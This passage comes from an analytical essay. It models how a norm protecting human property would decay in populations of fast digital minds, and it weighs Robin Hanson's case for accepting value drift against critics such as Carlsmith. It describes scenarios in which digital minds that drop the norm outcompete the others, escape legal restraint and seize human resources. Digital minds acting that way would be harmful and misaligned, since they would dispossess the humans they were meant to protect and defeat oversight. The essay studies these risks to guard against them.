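Over thirty calendar years at 100 times human speed, or 3,000 subjective years, a loss of 0.1% per subjective year leaves 5% of holders, and the abbeys' rate of 0.058% leaves 18%. To match the 50% that British families keep over thirty years, digital minds would need a loss rate of ln(2)/3,000, or 0.023% per subjective year. That is a hundredth of the families' rate and less than half the abbeys'. At 1,000 times human speed, it would have to be ten times lower.

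If the abbeys' rate applied to calendar years instead, 98% of the minds would still hold the norm. Whether 98% or 18% is the better estimate depends on what causes the losses.

It makes sense to measure losses from learning, argument and social pressure in subjective time, because a mind that thinks 100 times faster can go through 100 times as much of each in a year. But subjective time can mislead. Human adults' values do not change at a steady rate per hour of thought, and they shift most before about 40. What a mind learns also matters more than how long it runs. A mind that has scheduled ore trains for a thousand subjective years may never have encountered a new argument about human property. If an operator resets each instance to the stored original after every subjective year, the losses do not accumulate from one year to the next.

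For trained successors, the relevant measure of time is the number of handovers. If developers train a new edition every year, a norm goes through thirty handovers in thirty years. Keeping 85% of its holders each time, as the Amish do, would leave less than 1% at the end, while keeping 99% would leave 74%. To keep half the holders over the whole period, each handover would have to retain 97.7%. A new edition every month would mean 360 handovers, and even 99% retention would then leave less than 3%.

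Slow physical and political processes will still run on calendar time. Digital minds cannot dig a mine 100 times faster merely by thinking faster, and human courts and parliaments will still move at human speed. Outside forces closed an average of 0.11% of abbeys a year, a rate that would leave 97% of them open after thirty calendar years. But *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that faster thinking will speed up wars and shifts of power too. If upheavals came 100 times as often, the same outside forces would leave only 4% open after thirty calendar years.

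Hanson prefers to measure cultural change against the pace of the economy. In a debate that the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson says that the economy now doubles about every 15 years, and that a few hundred years ago it doubled about every 1,000. By this measure, British families were steadier than the abbeys. Families, losing 2.3% a year, keep 71% over a 15-year doubling, while a loss of 0.058% a year over a 1,000-year doubling leaves 56% of abbeys.

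This clock gives the bleakest forecast. If the digital economy doubled every three months, thirty years would contain 120 doublings, and a commitment that kept 71% at each doubling would disappear. But 120 doublings would multiply the economy by about 10^36. Growth would hit physical limits long before that, and if economic growth drives cultural change, cultural change should slow too.

Each of these clocks suits a different cause, so the estimate should use several at once. Let r be the share of holders that survives each handover, n the number of handovers, and μ the yearly loss to outside forces. Then

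share left = r^n × e^(-λ × s × T) × e^(-μ × T).

### Adding selection

The formula treats minds that lose the norm as if they multiplied no faster than the others. The earlier calculation of selection began with a few variants and followed their growth. Here new variants appear all the time, as instances lose the norm. If k is the loss per calendar year (λ × s) and g is the yearly rate at which variants outgrow holders, the ratio of variants to holders after T years is

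k / (k + g) × (e^((k + g) × T) - 1),

and the share of holders is 1 / (1 + ratio). The table assumes weekly rounds of copying for thirty years and leaves out handovers and outside forces.

| Loss per subjective year | No advantage for variants | 0.01% a round | 0.1% a round | 5% a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.023% | 50% | 48% | 28% | almost none |
| 0.058% | 18% | 16% | 7% | almost none |
| 0.1% | 5% | 4% | 2% | almost none |

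If variants gain a 0.01% advantage by not giving humans one ten-thousandth of resources, the results hardly change. An advantage of 5% has a much larger effect than any loss rate in the table. With that advantage and the abbeys' loss rate, variants would make up half of the population after about a year and a half.

Selection could also favour minds that keep their commitments, perhaps because others trust them more. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* suggests that organisations that avoid drift will tend to gain power over those that don't. The same commenter doubts this, because sharks have changed little but have not come to dominate the world. Evidence on either side is thin, so the table includes no bonus for keeping commitments.

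### A range for the running case

The last step is to combine the numbers for operators who behave differently. All three columns use the same loss to outside forces, 0.11% per calendar year.

| | Careful operator | Ordinary operator | Careless operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| New editions in thirty years | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Kept at each handover | 99% | 99% | 90% |
| Loss between handovers | Reset every subjective year | 0.058% per subjective year | 0.1% per subjective year |
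| Advantage of minds without the norm | None, because of limits on copying | 0.01% a round | 5% a round |
| Share still holding the norm | 92% | 11% | almost none |

The estimates range from about nine in ten to none. This range is not a confidence interval, because nobody knows how likely each kind of operator is or has measured r or λ for a digital mind that holds such a norm. The handover figures of 90% and 99% are assumptions, and the abbeys' rate comes from monks.

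The range is wide mainly because the operators make different choices, and only partly because estimates of human rates disagree. If the ordinary operator reset its instances and changed nothing else, the share would rise from 11% to about 69%, and almost all of the remaining loss would come from the thirty handovers. Even the careful operator depends on outsiders. If political upheavals sped up as much as the minds' thinking, its share would fall from 92% to under 4%.

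### Where constant rates and independence mislead

Assuming a constant rate of loss can make the norm look more fragile than it is, as it does with families. If half of the minds lose the norm at 0.001% per subjective year and the other half at 0.115%, the average is the abbeys' 0.058%. After 3,000 subjective years, 50% would still hold the norm, compared with 18% if all of them lost it at the average rate. Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.1%, the expected share still holding the norm by then is about 40%, roughly twice what the average of the two rates gives.

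The error can also be in the other direction. Benedict wrote his Rule about 1,500 years ago, so no abbey has followed it for 3,000 years. A long quiet period in the digital population might also end as abruptly as the abbeys' did when German rulers seized church lands.

Whether the minds keep or lose the norm independently matters even more. The formula gives 18% either way, but identical copies would nearly always keep or lose it together, so the chance that none of them keeps it would be close to 82%.

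Hanson's view of human culture supports the same conclusion. In a reply on Overcoming Bias, he says that most cultural drift isn't statistical fluctuation like that in DNA. Random fluctuations in a large population mostly cancel out, but a fashion moves everyone in the same direction. If digital minds change as he thinks people do, treating their losses as independent would give humans false confidence.

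### Hanson's case for allowing drift

None of these figures shows how much change people ought to accept. Hanson's proposed allowance draws on premises from several of his posts.

1. Humans are culturally very plastic, and over the last 100,000 years their cultures have changed at rates that roughly tracked technology and the economy.
2. Those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Even without AI, our descendants would soon have values very different from ours.
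3. We accept this in human descendants. We teach children when they are young, and each generation of adults is then free to change its culture.
4. Digital minds made in our image would be our descendants too. It should not matter much that they come from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting.
5. We should therefore accept changes in digital minds that are similar in style and degree, even if they come sooner.

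The first two premises and most of the fourth come from Overcoming Bias' *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, the third from Overcoming Bias' *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, and the conclusion from *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*.

Hanson's opponents dispute how much human values have changed. In Lantz's paraphrase, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggests that people keep changing their means while a core, such as wanting to be happy, stays the same. Hanson replies that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that most people from the past would come to endorse most modern values, and Hanson answers with a list of things they would hate, including our neglect of their gods, lineages and elders. The retention figures for religion fit Hanson's premise in Britain but not in India.

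The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which can mean two things. People may leave their grandchildren free because they think it is right, or because they can't control them. Hanson thinks it is right. Lantz portrays him as asking why our descendants shouldn't choose what they become, as we do, and comparing the denial of that choice to people in 1960 deciding what all future computers could be like.

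In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a version of this argument that appeals to our being glad that the ancient Greeks did not force their values on us. He replies that almost anyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values, and that future beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad we had left them alone. He asks instead whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, once they had thought it through. If somebody could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by Aristotle's own standards.

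Hanson cannot easily use that defence, because he thinks reasoning had little to do with how values changed. If he is right, the Greeks might still be horrified after full reflection. Following their example would then mean accepting a future that would horrify us after full reflection, and Carlsmith asks why that would be good. Carlsmith credits Hanson with noticing the problem and says he is uneasy about trying to control future people's values. Carlsmith's test is better for deciding which changes to accept, because it distinguishes reforms from disasters and Hanson's allowance does not.

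### What "similar in degree" would allow

To put a number on Hanson's allowance, we again have to choose between calendar time and subjective time. Suppose that humans without digital minds would lose half of some commitment over the next thirty years, at the British families' rate. If we use calendar time, digital minds are also allowed to lose half of it in those thirty years. At 100 times human speed, that means losing no more than 0.023% per subjective year, as calculated earlier.

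Hanson rejects that reading, since he would accept digital minds reaching any given cultural distance sooner than humans would. On his reading, thirty calendar years could bring as much change as humans would have gone through in 3,000, and at the families' rate none of the commitment would remain. Hanson's version therefore limits only how the minds change, not how much they change by any date. If human cultures can eventually reach almost any values, as he told Grace, even that limit excludes little.

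The comparison also depends on how human values would have changed without digital minds, which nobody can observe. The human rates in the table differ by a factor of more than 200, so someone could cite British churchgoing to argue for a generous allowance for drift, or the abbeys to argue for a strict one.

### A human range of values

Readers of Overcoming Bias raised another objection when Hanson asked why they accepted drift in biological descendants but were "more picky" about digital minds. One answered that our biological descendants will only come up with things a mind with human emotions can think of, while digital minds have no such limit. Another added that outsiders can edit a digital mind directly. It is easy to convince a person of some false beliefs, such as that he is Jesus, but direct editing could also make a digital mind believe that it is the Golden Gate Bridge, which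 is very hard to convince a person of.

Hanson replied that the range of human values seems "plenty terrifying enough". He also expects AIs to stay fairly close to us, because developers will design them for jobs shaped for people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into the human economy will have human-like values. The objection is weak for emulations, at least until someone edits them, because they start with human minds. It is much stronger for trained successors, since a company could give them emotions and motives that no person has had.

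For the protective norm, though, the implications of Hanson's reply matter more than whether it answers the objection. Human history includes slavery, conquest and the burning of Jews by their neighbours, so a population of digital minds could stay well within the range of human values and still take everything that humans own.

### Change faster than people can respond

When human values drift slowly, most people who would object die before the change has gone very far. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson pointed out that faster change with equal or longer lifespans means more conflict, because older people must live alongside younger, more powerful generations whose values they dislike.

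He has since said much the same about AI. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he accepts that living humans might see changes that would otherwise have taken thousands of years. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he hopes that obsolete minds could retire peacefully and live off their investments, but admits this is far from assured if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years do now. That is the hundredfold speed-up assumed here, at which a forty-year-old with 45 years left would live through 4,500 subjective years of the minds' history.

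Institutions could not keep up either. The litigation over Girard's school took more than a decade, and a decade is a thousand subjective years for these minds. With four-year government terms, they would think for 400 years between one election and the next.

Hanson is more relaxed about whether anyone can adapt. In Lantz's paraphrase, he says change will not happen faster than "we" can adapt, and when Mowshowitz asks who "we" are, he answers that it is whoever dominates the economy. In the running case that would be the digital minds, so the reassurance does not cover the humans the norm protects. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as saying a transition of about a decade leaves plenty of time for ordinary testing to catch problems. The critic doubts that past growth trends support that forecast. Testing would also have to continue after the transition, when humans would depend on faster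 minds to do most of it.

### Those whom past drift harmed

An allowance based on past human behavior includes changes that were disastrous for other people. One reader asked Hanson why a dominant digital culture would not exterminate humans, and he replied that farmers did not exterminate all foragers and that industrial societies have not exterminated traditional farmers. Another reader answered that foragers survived mainly where farmers couldn't reach them or didn't want their land. In the running case, humans hold mines, land and power stations that digital minds would want.

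Hanson's better reply is that safety never depended much on shared values. Economists, he writes in Quillette, think people rarely rob one another or revolt mainly because of legal punishment and social disapproval, not ingrained altruism. Working adults could kill all the retired people and take their savings, but a group that tried this would have to fear becoming the next target. If law protects humans in the same way, the norm could hold even after losing its believers, so the loss rates for values exaggerate the danger.

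Carlsmith objects that Hanson assumes laws would still bind AIs once they held most of the hard power. Retired people are also an easier case than they look, because workers have parents and expect to retire themselves, while most digital minds will never be human and have no reason to worry about how humans are treated. A law would protect humans only while enough digital minds kept enforcing it.

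These objections don't defeat Hanson's whole argument, but they suggest limiting the allowance to matters that mostly concern the digital minds themselves, such as their art, their religion, or how they organise their work and families. In those matters, his comparison with children is fair, and controlling the minds would need a strong justification. But losing the protective norm would be like a daughter robbing the neighbours, which parents don't accept even if they accept her new religion.

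### Some stability without freezing mistakes

Holding one norm steady while the rest of a culture changes requires some of the mechanisms that *AGI and Lock-in* describes. The paper suggests that it might be good to make some things, such as basic human rights, predictable for a very long time. It also says that some stability may be needed to stop anyone from permanently locking in bad values, and that human leaders may need more of it just to live out their natural lifespans. But it warns that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

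The means are similar in both cases. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines digital communities whose software resets everyone to an earlier state if the wrong party wins power or the dominant religion changes. He finds the idea disturbing because it could make authoritarian rule last, but notes that it could also permanently protect particular human rights. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds in *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* that people may learn to edit their own beliefs and preferences, so a zealot could choose never to doubt his religion again.

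Hanson objects to giving anyone the power to prevent change, and in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias) he criticises the philosopher William MacAskill for wanting a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. He also doubts that anything would last forever, since even a power that ruled Earth would meet alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. But that would not help people living under the wrong rules for the next century.

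Leaving everything open is still dangerous. Karnofsky argues that a society that avoids lock-in keeps getting new chances to choose it, and that even a few years under a government that wants lock-in could make it last indefinitely. Suppose an open digital society has a 0.1% chance per subjective year of locking in some set of values. If it runs at 100 times human speed, it has a 95% chance of doing so within thirty calendar years. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that the variance in how valuable the future will be will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from people.

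Another proposal is to hold off on major drift until people can judge it better. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* hopes that progress in philosophy will eventually let people tell good directions of change from bad ones, and thinks the attempt deserves more than the next ten years out of a billion. The commenter admits that progress might never come and that waiting could stifle the future for good. When Grace makes a similar suggestion, Lantz has Hanson reply that delay probably makes little difference in the long run, and that people learn about most things by doing them. That is a good argument for letting digital minds experiment with how they live, but a poor one for letting them experiment with human property, because the humans might not survive to learn from the results.

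A delay need not be permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution could make itself stable for a few decades at first, then extend the period as its members became surer of their values. The paper presents this partly as a warning, since starting with a limited period makes lock-in easier to begin. The same approach would also let the founders of the protective norm fix it for a limited period and correct mistakes at each renewal.

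Humans and digital minds would experience the time between reviews very differently. A review every thirty calendar years would leave digital minds under a mistaken clause for 3,000 subjective years, which would be a serious wrong if they are conscious. A review every thirty subjective years would happen about every four months, too often for human voters to follow. The founders could instead let digital minds propose changes at any time, and let changes that leave humans as well protected as before take effect at once. Changes that weakened that protection would take effect only after humans consented, on their own timetable.
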